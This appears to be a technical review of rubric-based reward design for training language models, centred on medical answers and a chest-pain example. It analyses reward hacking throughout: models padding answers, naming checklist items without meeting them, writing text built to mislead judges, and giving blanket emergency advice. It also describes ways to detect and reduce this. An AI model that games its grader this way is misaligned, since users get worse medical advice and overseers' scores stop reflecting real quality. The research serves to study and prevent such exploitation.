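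The error rates also need intervals. If a grader catches 45 of 50 real failures, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. If it wrongly fails 48 of 950 sound responses, its false-fail rate is probably between 3.8% and 6.6%. Across that false-fail range, with 5% true failures and 90% sensitivity, between 42% and 55% of its fail verdicts would be right. These intervals assume independent responses. When a test set contains many responses to the same prompt, the intervals should be wider, and the evaluator can estimate them by resampling whole prompts.

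Benchmarks should also publish results with and without the critical-failure rule, using the four categories in the PLAB table. An evaluator would count how many responses pass on both the total and the critical items, fail only on the total, fail only on a critical item, and fail on both. The rule changes the result only for responses that pass on the total but fail on a critical item, so experts should check those first.

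## How models exploit a weighted checklist

Changing the scoring rule changes a finished model's grade but not its answers. During training, the rule also shapes the answers, because each update favours the responses that scored higher. Over hundreds of updates, the model learns which points are easiest to earn. Researchers call it reward hacking when the model's score rises but the quality of its answers stays the same or falls.

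### Why easy items come first

If the model meets criterion *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, its expected score under a weighted sum without penalties is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Making a model more likely to meet an item raises its expected score in proportion to the item's weight, however hard the item is and whatever else the response lacks. In the chest-pain rubric, a model gains 25 percentage points by learning to always give the emergency advice, and the same amount by learning the five small courtesies. It is likely to learn the courtesies first, because they fit almost any prompt, while giving the advice requires recognising which prompts describe an emergency.

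*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes this argument about the incentive but doesn't claim to prove what training will do. The paper then tests the argument on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The researchers trained the model for 300 steps on medical prompts, most with 20 to 30 criteria, and used ByteDance's Doubao-mini as the judge. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

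Two HealthBench scores measure the results, both with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. "Coverage" is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. "Appropriateness" is the score on HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria, which were held out of training. One of these criteria is whether a response states an emergency referral clearly.

Training the 4B model raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but its held-out score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger Qwen3-8B's held-out score fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the 4B training with regular checks, most of the loss came in the first 50 steps, when the held-out score fell from 55.8 to 35.9.

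After training, the 4B model wrote about four times as much. It replied to the test prompt "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for that prompt. One criterion requires that an emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

The held-out criteria cover matters such as communication and hedging as well as critical items, so a 28-point fall in the score doesn't mean that the model left out emergency advice 28% more often. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did the scoring instead of clinicians. On HealthBench's test of graders, which weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally, its agreement with physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on criteria about complex responses, where it scored 0.45 and the average physician scored 0.57.

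### Four ways to measure the problem

Held-out criteria work only if they test something the training rubric doesn't already reward. Scores on a second list of facts to mention would probably have risen along with coverage.

Responses can also be compared blind, without a rubric. The judge sees the prompt and two unlabelled responses, once in each order, and picks the more useful one. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs that had a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. DeepSeek gave no clear verdict on 93 of its 300 pairs, so its 66% covers only the other 207.

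Developers can also regrade the same responses with a judge from another model family. The table shows the held-out medical scores from three judges, including Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. ProRubric is the paper's alternative to the weighted sum.

| Judge | Untrained model | Trained on weighted sum | Trained with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |
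| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 20.3 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 75.9 |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, but the one related to the training judge shows a loss of only 8 points. The share of physician criteria that Doubao-lite passed and DeepSeek failed rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% after. The model may therefore have learned both to collect easy points and to satisfy one family of judges. A developer who checks progress only with the training judge or a closely related model will see much less of the damage.

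Repeating this check during training shows when the problem starts. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to difficult HealthBench questions. Both scores rose until around step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A stricter judge would give lower scores throughout, so strictness can't explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions.

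*MetaRubric* (2026) reports a similar split on HealthBench prompts, where the training reward rose while three stronger judges gave the responses lower ratings. The training judge sometimes gave credit for requirements that the response had left out completely. No scoring formula can correct that error, because it calculates the score from the judge's wrong verdict.

The fourth method needs no training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made small edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical prompts and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

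| Edit | Change under the weighted sum |
|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |

Deleting the key advice changed the reward by about as much as a harmless paraphrase did. If the two effects add up, an answer that loses its main recommendation and gains one medical term would score about 6 points higher. This test takes little enough effort to run on every new rubric. It shows which edits change the reward, but not whether a model will learn to exploit it.

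A stronger judge that uses the same rubric can find credit that the response didn't earn, but it can't detect faults that the rubric doesn't mention. A blind comparison can reveal those faults, but the judge may be biased toward long or short answers.

To test detection methods, researchers need a case where they know what the model is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) creates such cases by giving the judge a known bias. The researchers can then see when the model starts to exploit the bias and whether a monitoring program detects it.

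### Length, weights and other explanations

Several things besides the sum could have caused the held-out score to fall. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests them by changing one part of the training at a time. All figures in the table are for the 4B model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge.

| Training | Coverage | Held-out score | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
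| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical items weighted three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for moving away from the original model | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |

Length is the most obvious explanation, but it can't be the main one, because a model trained on the same criteria in groups scored 34.9 with answers of about 10,400 characters. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but raised the held-out score by only 1.1 points. That test doesn't rule out length completely, since the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

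The prompts and the responses chosen with these rubrics are not harmful in themselves, judging by a separate model that the researchers trained to imitate good responses released with the rubrics, without any reward. It scored 66.3 on the held-out criteria, above the untrained model, and did about as well as ProRubric on coverage. The comparison is loose, since this model had finished answers to copy and the others did not. This model also scored lower on other tests, including a drop of 5.7 points on a medical multiple-choice test.

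A strong penalty for moving away from the original model prevented most of the damage, but also about two thirds of the coverage gain. With weaker penalties, the held-out score stayed between 25.8 and 27.9, and coverage fell as well.

In the weighting test, the researchers tripled the weight of criteria labelled critical, which were 13.5% of the total, removed the weight of formatting and duplicate items, and gave needless tests a small penalty. The held-out score didn't improve. In a rubric with 30 criteria of initially equal weight, this change would give each of about four critical items roughly 9% of the points, so a response that missed one could still score 91%. The experiment shows that tripling is not enough, but it doesn't test a weight large enough to outweigh all the ordinary items together.

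### Groups of criteria that must all hold

ProRubric keeps the requirements but changes how they earn points. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task, such as ruling out an emergency, planning tests and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its points only if the response meets every criterion in it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i\in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i\in k}|w_i|$$

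Here *q*ᵢ is 1 if the response meets a desirable criterion or avoids a listed fault, and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only if every *q* in group *k* is 1. *W*ₖ is the group's total weight.

Each group also has a failure clause, which names an error, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points whatever else the response contains. In practice, the language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph ending in its failure clause, and the judge gives one verdict on the whole paragraph instead of separate verdicts that are multiplied together.

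In the paper's example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points, and ProRubric turns them into four groups:

| Group | Points | Fails, for example, if the response |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 | presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | mentions only harmless ones |
| Expected examinations | 36 | leaves out scans of both regions |
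| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon |

ProRubric still adds up the groups' points, so a response that treats the accident as non-urgent fails the first group but can earn the other 174 points, or 75% of the total. A critical failure may therefore not decide the grade. A response that sends the user straight to hospital could also lose all 59 points in the first group for omitting advice not to eat or drink, which is a less serious failure.

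Grouping has a similar effect on the chest-pain rubric. Suppose the first group contains the emergency advice and the two warning-sign items (20 points), the second contains the causes and medical history (10), and the third contains the five courtesies (10). Response A fails the first group and passes the other two, while B does the reverse. Both score 50%, so grouping removes A's lead but doesn't put B ahead.

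Grouping items changes how much the model gains by improving on each one. If the items are independent, the gain from raising *p*ᵢ is proportional to the group's share of the points multiplied by the probability that the response meets every other item in the group. Suppose a model gives the emergency advice 10% of the time and meets each warning-sign item 90% of the time. When item points are summed, each percentage point of improvement on the advice is worth twice as much as on a warning-sign item. When the items are grouped, it is worth nine times as much, because the warning-sign items earn no points unless the response also gives the advice.

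The incentive is weak when the model rarely meets any of a group's items. When the researchers merged all criteria into a single group, every response got the same reward in about two thirds of the batches, so the model could learn nothing from those batches.

Under ProRubric, naming an item raised the score by 2.2 points instead of 7.3, and a needless test lowered it by 5.8. The next table shows how several ways of combining the criteria affected training.

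| Reward | Coverage | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Original criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall rating of the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |

ProRubric scored 10.8 points higher than the weighted sum on the held-out criteria, but still 17.3 points lower than the untrained model. In blind medical comparisons with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric over the untrained model about two thirds of the time, but GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model 80% of the time. For someone who cares most about appropriate medical answers, these results don't show that the training was worthwhile.

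These results also don't show that groups have to be strict, because partial credit and a single overall rating did about as well. This agrees with the earlier finding by Gunjal and colleagues that one overall rating worked best. The failure clauses added 2.3 points, less than the usual variation between ProRubric's three runs. There is stronger evidence that scoring every item separately and adding up the points did worse than all the alternatives.

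ProRubric did better when combined with a moderate penalty for moving away from the original model. Its coverage reached 30.5 and its held-out score 48.0, with answers of about 4,900 characters. With the same penalty, the weighted sum reached 27.7 on coverage and 27.9 on the held-out score.

### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

The researchers also trained models on science questions, general dialogue and writing tasks. To compare the four fields, they asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro whether each response dealt with the main request first, suited the user, left out unhelpful or repeated material, and separated well-supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns show how much edits to the untrained model's answers raised the weighted sum.

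| Field | Untrained model | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Both kinds of addition raised the reward most in medicine, which also had the largest losses. In science, a criterion may require a derivation, which a model can't fake by naming a term. Most naming edits there left the reward unchanged, but adding correct, unrequested material still raised it.

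The writing results are a problem for the theory, because the writing rubric rewarded unrequested substance almost as much as the medical rubric did, yet the answers improved. The paper suggests that writing models may work the added material into the text instead of tacking it on, but it leaves the question open. The science rubrics also had only 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 in the other fields, so differences between subjects are hard to separate from differences between rubrics.

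The judges' verdicts differed most on science. In pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the trained model 99% of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna picked the untrained one 90% of the time. The trained answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges seem to have weighted completeness differently. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on whether the reader wanted a survey or a short answer.

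### Rubrics that leave out what to avoid

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues had seen the same reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and again with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check the results.

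To separate real progress from judge errors, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject. It rose from 39% to 65% in medicine with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted a response that met only part of a requirement, inferred something the response never stated, or accepted the right topic instead of the right claim. A judge making the last mistake might accept "see a doctor if the pain continues" as emergency advice.

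The team also found a warning sign that developers can measure without an outside judge. They had the model write a response while it could see the rubric, then compared how likely it was to write that response with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the model learned during training what the rubric rewards, and it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked. This helps a developer decide when to stop training, but it can't detect faults that the rubric omits.

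The reversal remained even with the stronger judge. In medicine, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's scores rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics contain. Criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and unwanted-content criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add a disclaimer to any medical answer, so this also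 fits the argument that training favours items that are easy to satisfy.

The evidence is a correlation. The team didn't train a model on a rubric with more criteria of the second kind, and it ran each set-up only once.

*QUBRIC* (2026) describes a related conflict between criteria about reasoning and criteria that set limits on the answer. When both had equal weight, training raised success on the reasoning criteria by 91 percentage points and lowered success on the limits by 30. Longer explanations helped meet the reasoning criteria but violated the limits. After the researchers redesigned the questions and rubrics together and gave content more weight than format, success improved on every type of criterion. They changed several things at once, so the weights alone may not explain the improvement.

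### Mistakes among the highest-scoring responses

A rubric can be right about most responses and still mislead training if it ranks the best ones badly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show why in a simplified model where the reward may put responses in the wrong order. How much each response counts towards the model's average quality after training depends on its place in the reward's ranking:

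$$\text{average quality} = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,m(u)\,du, \qquad m(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

Here *u* is a response's position in that ranking, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), *Q*(*u*) is its true quality, and *m*(*u*) is its influence on the average. A smaller *β* lets training move the model further from its starting point. Influence rises steeply towards the top of the ranking. With *β* = 0.1, the top tenth has 63% of the influence and the bottom tenth less than 0.01%. Ranking Response A above a safe answer therefore matters far more than mistaking one bad response for another.

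Ordinary rubrics were weakest in this range. Zhang and colleagues compared rubric scores with GPT-4.1's preferences and found that the initial rubrics gave the preferred response a higher score in 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% from a stronger one. They counted ties as mistakes, so 40.3% doesn't mean the rubrics were worse than guessing. In many pairs, both responses may have met the same criteria.

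The proposed remedy is to find the two highest-scoring responses, ask a language model what separates them, add the difference to the rubric and repeat. For one patient with serious symptoms, two responses tied until the rubric required them to say that urgent imaging was needed. With four such comparisons, accuracy on the stronger model's pairs rose to between 47.9% and 49.2%.

Better rubrics also improved training. In health, the trained model beat a stronger version of itself on 34.4% of prompts, up from 21.7% with the initial rubrics, and its HealthBench score rose from 30.0% to 35.1%. Performance still declined eventually, but much later. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the head-to-head comparisons, so the HealthBench gain is the more independent evidence. Zhang and colleagues used a plain weighted average throughout and acknowledge that it is not the best way to combine criteria.

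### Whether to blame the sum or the rubric

The best evidence against summing criterion scores is the test that grouped the medical criteria without changing their wording. Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that training had lost on the held-out criteria. Missing criteria can't explain that gain, because both models were trained on the same criteria. The single overall rating recovered slightly more, but some of that gain may come from making up for gaps in the rubric, since a judge that gives one rating can mark an answer down for rambling even if no criterion mentions it.

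The same paper contains evidence for the other explanation. In an extra experiment, the researchers added one general criterion to every rubric, which was that the response should answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the user. The table shows the held-out scores. The untrained model scored 54.1.

| Reward | Original criteria | With the extra criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
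| One overall rating | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Under a plain sum, this one criterion recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping did. It carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, so a response that failed it lost a sizable share of the score. According to the paper, it also closely resembles what the held-out criteria check, so part of the gain may come from training on something similar to the test.

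In medicine, neither explanation alone accounts for the loss. Changing how the criteria combine and adding the missing criterion together recovered about 60% of it. The two faults also make each other worse, because a sum adds points for every addition that matches the list, and an incomplete list deducts nothing for the clutter. In science, the rubric's wording seems to matter more, because grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

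Other remedies fit this mixed account. *RubricArmor* (2026) attributes the problem to defects in the rubric and repairs them before training. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) rewards precision instead of coverage, where precision usually means the share of a response's content that is wanted. On a seven-point scale, answers from the model trained on precision scored 2.64 points higher for conciseness and 1.67 higher for safety than those from a model trained on coverage. They were no less complete, and their overall quality was also higher than the untrained model's. GPT-5.4 gave these ratings, so other judges or people need to confirm them.

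In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues kept both the rubric and the sum unchanged but ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. Late in training, the stronger judge's scores were up to 2 points higher in medicine and 7 points higher in science for the 8B model than without dropout. Scores still fell from their peak, so dropout slowed the exploitation but did not stop it.

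For a rubric with a critical item, it makes sense to change the formula so that ordinary points can't make up for missing that item, and to add a criterion against burying it. None of these studies reports how often a trained model left out the one thing the user needed. A direct test would train models on the same prompts under different scoring rules, then have clinicians count how many answers omit the emergency advice and how many give it too late in the answer to be useful.

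## What happens when models are trained against critical-item rules

A weighted sum lets a model collect easy points even when it misses a critical item. A gate removes those points, so a response to the chest-pain question earns nothing if it leaves out the emergency advice. But a model may pass the gate so rarely that it learns almost nothing, or it may find ways to pass that don't help the user.

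### A gate for essential items

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used a gate to train Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model that answers questions about images. Language models wrote the rubrics, which average about three criteria per question, and labelled each criterion essential or additional. Where a criterion has an exact answer, the judge only extracts the response's answer and a program checks it. For the other criteria, the judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is

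$$m_{\text{content}} \times m_{\text{format}} \times \sum_k w_k s_k$$

where *s* is the score on a criterion and *w* its weight. The content gate, *m*<sub>content</sub>, is 0 if the response scores below 0.5 on any essential item, or if it only partly meets two or more of them. The format gate, *m*<sub>format</sub>, is 0 if the response gets stuck repeating itself or mixes languages. Otherwise both are 1.

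This gate lets a response pass with one essential item only half met. Suppose Response A in the chest-pain example added "see a doctor soon" and the judge gave it half credit for the emergency advice. A would then pass and score 35 of 40 points, or 87.5%, ahead of B's 62.5%. The gate should require full credit on any item that other items can't make up for.

Whether a response passes can also depend on the other responses to the same question. Before applying the gate, the method stretches each criterion's scores within that group so that small differences count. Suppose a response copies a label from a diagram with 60% accuracy, and the threshold for stretching is 50%. If the group's scores run from 40% to 100%, the 60% becomes 33% and the response fails. If the group's scores run from 60% to 100%, the 60% becomes 50%, which counts as partly met. This may help a model learn to copy labels,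 but a safety requirement should be applied the same way in every group.

Yu and colleagues compared their method with training that rewards only a checkable final answer. The table gives the average score on 15 public benchmarks after training on each of three sets of questions. The model averaged 73.5 before this training.

| Training questions | Final answer only | Rubric with gates |
|---|---|---|
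| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points can't be credited to the gate, because the rubrics, program checks, stretched scores and specially trained judge were also new, and Yu and colleagues report no run without the gate. For each method, they also picked the best of ten saved versions using the same 15 benchmarks, which probably inflates both methods' scores. The experiment still shows that a model can improve under a gate when rubrics are short and the questions suit its ability. On the questions kept for training, the untrained model's average rubric score was between 0.31 and 0.42.

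*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a veto to prohibitions instead. If the judge confirms that a response commits a listed error, such as describing an object that isn't in the image, the response loses its credit for the final answer and for every desirable item. On one set of benchmarks, the model averaged 66.25 when trained on final answers alone and 67.74 when the reward also included the rubric, but this comparison, too, doesn't isolate the veto's effect.

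### Strict rewards against partial credit

The closest test of strictness itself comes from instruction following, where a prompt makes several demands at once. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared three rewards based on the same rubrics. The model scored 58.1 overall when trained with a reward of 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise, 53.6 when rewarded for the share of criteria met, and 55.7 with an equal mix of the two. The paper suggests that the strict reward pushes the model to meet every demand, and that partial credit may pass on more of the judge's errors. The strict reward may also have had an advantage because instruction-following benchmarks count success in a similar way.

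Partial credit can also slow learning when one requirement is much easier than another. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. In some cases, giving 0.5 for each constraint met slowed progress towards meeting both. When the model started out about equally likely to meet either constraint, partial credit and the strict reward both tended to work well. The chest-pain rubric is similarly unbalanced, because its courtesies are much easier to meet than its emergency advice.

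Both experiments concern rules that every response must satisfy, so they support strict grading only for must-have items. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, applies strict grading only to such items. It gives a positive reward only when a response meets every item on the list, and none of the items are optional. For 14,000 of its prompts, a program can check every constraint, which also removes the judge's errors.

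### When every response fails

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. If a model meets the critical items 2% of the time, the chance that all eight responses in a group fail is

$$0.98^8 = 85\%$$

The model learns nothing from those groups. Sixteen responses would still leave 72% of groups without a pass, and even 64 would leave 27%.

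Several moderately difficult items can cause the same problem. If a model meets each of five critical items half the time, independently, it meets all five 3% of the time. At that rate, 78% of groups of eight responses contain none that pass.

In the remaining groups, the gate can hide differences in quality. Yu and colleagues subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. When only one response in eight passes, that response gets a value of 2.65 whatever its total score. A response that says only "Call emergency services now" would then be reinforced as strongly as a thorough answer that includes the same advice. The ordinary items affect training only when at least two responses in a group pass.

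One solution is to give partial credit below the gate, but only for progress towards the critical item. *ScopeIF* (2026) does something similar for constraints that a program can check. A failed constraint earns more the closer the response came to meeting it, but all the partial credit together is worth less than one fully met constraint. For the chest-pain question, "go to hospital today" could earn more than "see a doctor if it continues", with both scoring below any response that says to call now. Points for headings and sympathy would teach the model nothing about the emergency. However, the judge has to grade degrees of urgency, which is harder than deciding whether the response says to call now.

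Grouping criteria, as ProRubric does, also keeps a learning signal, but points from other groups can then make up for a critical failure.

A trainer can also supply a successful response when the model produces none. *RuACT* (2026) generates responses with help from the rubric and uses one only if its total score beats that of the best unaided response. Of 10,780 such attempts, 44.9% passed this test. Dropping the test lowered the HealthBench score from 38.6% to 37.5%, apparently because some guided responses met the targeted criteria at the expense of other criteria. But comparing totals is the wrong test for a critical item, because it would reject Response B, which contains the emergency advice, if the best unaided response was A. The test should compare responses on critical items before comparing their totals.

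*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) instead removes the constraints that a response failed to meet from the instruction, so that the same response becomes a correct answer to an easier request. This makes sense if the user asked for three paragraphs and a rhyme and the model managed only the paragraphs. It would be dangerous for the chest-pain question, because a person with those symptoms would still need an ambulance after the instruction was edited.

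A gate can also decide which groups of responses to learn from, while another reward ranks the responses. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) takes its main reward from a token-by-token signal and uses the rubric only to reject groups in which every answer fails a basic requirement. This filtering worked better than adding the rubric scores to the main reward on both a medical dataset and a text-revision task, where the combined reward led the model to stop revising altogether. If all eight answers in a group are unsafe, rejecting the group keeps training from favouring the most polished one. But if 85% of groups fail, filtering also discards most of the prompts that the model most needs to learn from.

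### Credit for each criterion

Because a single reward applies to the whole response, training can discourage a good sentence when the rest of the answer is weak. Zhu, Ma and colleagues found in *CoCA* (October 2026) that 54.6% of responses in training on medical tasks had an overall result that pointed in the opposite direction from the result on at least one criterion.

CoCA first works out how each criterion contributed to the response's lead or deficit within its group:

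$$\text{credit} = \frac{w}{W}\,(z-\bar z)$$

Here *w* is the criterion's point value and *W* is the total of all positive points in the rubric. The variable *z* is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 otherwise, and *z̄* is the share of the group that meets it.

Suppose seven of eight chest-pain responses are like A and one is like B. B then scores 10.9 percentage points below the group's average under the plain sum, so ordinary training makes all of B less likely, including the sentence about calling emergency services. CoCA splits this deficit into +21.9 points for the emergency advice, −10.9 for the missing question about medical history and −21.9 for the five missing courtesies.

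CoCA then divides the credit among the words in the response. For each of the two criteria with the largest effects, it runs the model on the response again with the criterion added to the context and measures how much the model's prediction of each next word changes. Words where the prediction changes most get more of that criterion's credit. The emergency sentence can therefore become more likely even though B as a whole scored below average.

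Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science questions. Across seven benchmarks, the average score rose from 55.3% before training to 60.3% with ordinary rubric training and 64.5% with CoCA. CoCA also beat ordinary training on tests with fixed answers, including MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where it scored 77.6% compared with 73.8%. When the researchers shuffled the credit among the words at random, the average fell to 53.1%, below the untrained model, so correct placement seems to matter a great deal.

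CoCA also fixed more faults than ordinary training and caused fewer new ones. In medicine, the model trained with CoCA met 46.3% of the criteria the untrained model had missed, compared with 36.7% after ordinary training. It stopped meeting 8.6% of the criteria the untrained model had met, compared with 10.8%. These rates cover all criteria, so they don't show how often the model corrected a critical failure.

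The reward is still a weighted sum, and B's words still receive negative credit on average. CoCA makes better use of rare successes, but it can't help when the whole group fails an item. If no response gives the emergency advice, *z* and *z̄* are both 0, so the credit is also 0.

### Passing the gate without helping the user

Early in training, most passes may be mistakes. Suppose the model gives the emergency advice 2% of the time, and the judge passes 10% of the responses that lack it and fails 5% of those that include it. The judge then passes 11.7% of all responses, but only about one in six of those contains the advice. Random mistakes mostly add noise, but if the judge tends to pass a particular kind of inadequate response, training makes that kind more common.

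A response can name the required action without taking it. In an example from *MetaRubric*, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

To find out how common this is, the researchers took 1,000 responses that a judge had marked as correct during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion, leaving only the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Some of the deletions may have been incomplete, but errors anywhere near this common would make a gate almost useless. In the chest-pain example, a judge might accept "chest pain can be an emergency" as advice to call an ambulance.

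*MetaRubric* makes this harder by asking the judge for three scores on each criterion: whether the response meets it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. It counts only the lowest of the three. Removing these evidence checks and a related limit on unsupported claims lowered the score by 1.2 points on difficult HealthBench questions and by 2.6 points on a dental X-ray benchmark. Each result comes from one training run.

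A gate that checks only whether the advice appears would also pass a reply that gives it late, as one model trained on a weighted sum did. No one seems to have measured how often this happens under a gate, but the gate gives the model no reason to put the advice first. The criterion could require the advice in the first two sentences, which a judge can check. *MetaRubric* also lowers the reward by up to half for responses that are irrelevant, incoherent or padded. This discourages long answers in general, but a short answer can still leave the advice to call an ambulance until the end.

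Judges can also give credit for text that only sounds like it meets the requirement. Yu and colleagues tested their judge on 1,000 deliberately faulty responses, a quarter of them designed to win undeserved credit through confident or technical-sounding language. The table shows how often the judge wrongly gave credit with and without the usual program checks.

| Faulty response | With program checks | Without |
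|---|---|---|
| Off topic | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Plausible but wrong | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Discusses the question but gives no final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Written to mislead the judge | 18.0% | 21.2% |

The judge's accuracy on normal responses was almost identical in the two set-ups (95.0% and 95.3%), so testing on normal responses would not have revealed this difference in resistance to manipulation. Hiding the correct answer from the judge also helped, as its error rate on the misleading responses rose to 22.4% when it could see the answer.

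The damage a weakness does depends on whether the model discovers it and how much reward it then brings. Wang and colleagues use this distinction in their experiments with deliberately biased judges. Developers can watch for both by tracking the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge rejects, a measure from the dropout experiments by Yang and colleagues. For a gated reward, they should calculate this share for the critical items alone, since an average over all criteria could hide a rise on the one item that opens the gate.

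A model trained against prohibitions may take a different shortcut and say less. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, deducts 0.6 if the final response contains no reasoning, because a model might otherwise drop its reasoning to avoid breaking a safety rule. Runs that hit the length limit before finishing get a fixed −0.5 instead of a rubric score.

### Emergency advice for everyone

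The simplest way to pass the emergency item is to tell every user to call an ambulance. Suppose 5% of training prompts describe emergencies, and only their rubrics mention emergency advice. A model that always gives the advice passes the item on those prompts and loses nothing on the other 95%, so it doesn't have to learn to recognize emergencies.

The remedy is a matching item for non-emergencies, such as "Does not tell the user to call emergency services". To build such cases, *MetaRubric* pairs each training prompt with a copy in which one relevant fact is different, and grades each response against the rubric for its own version. One prompt might describe crushing chest pain, while its copy describes a sore chest muscle after lifting weights. A model that always advises calling emergency services would fail on the copy.

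The two items shouldn't carry the same penalty, because missing a heart attack is worse than an unnecessary call. Let *L* be the points lost for leaving out needed advice and *c* the points lost for giving it needlessly. If the probability of an emergency is *q*, giving the advice costs (1 − *q*)*c* on average and withholding it costs *qL*. The model therefore does better by giving the advice when

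$$q > \frac{c}{c+L}$$

If a needless referral and a missed emergency both trigger a critical-failure rule, their penalties (*c* and *L*) are equal, and the model scores best by referring only when an emergency is more likely than not. That threshold is far too high for chest pain. If the grader instead deducts 100 points for a missed emergency and 10 for a needless referral, the threshold falls to about 9%.

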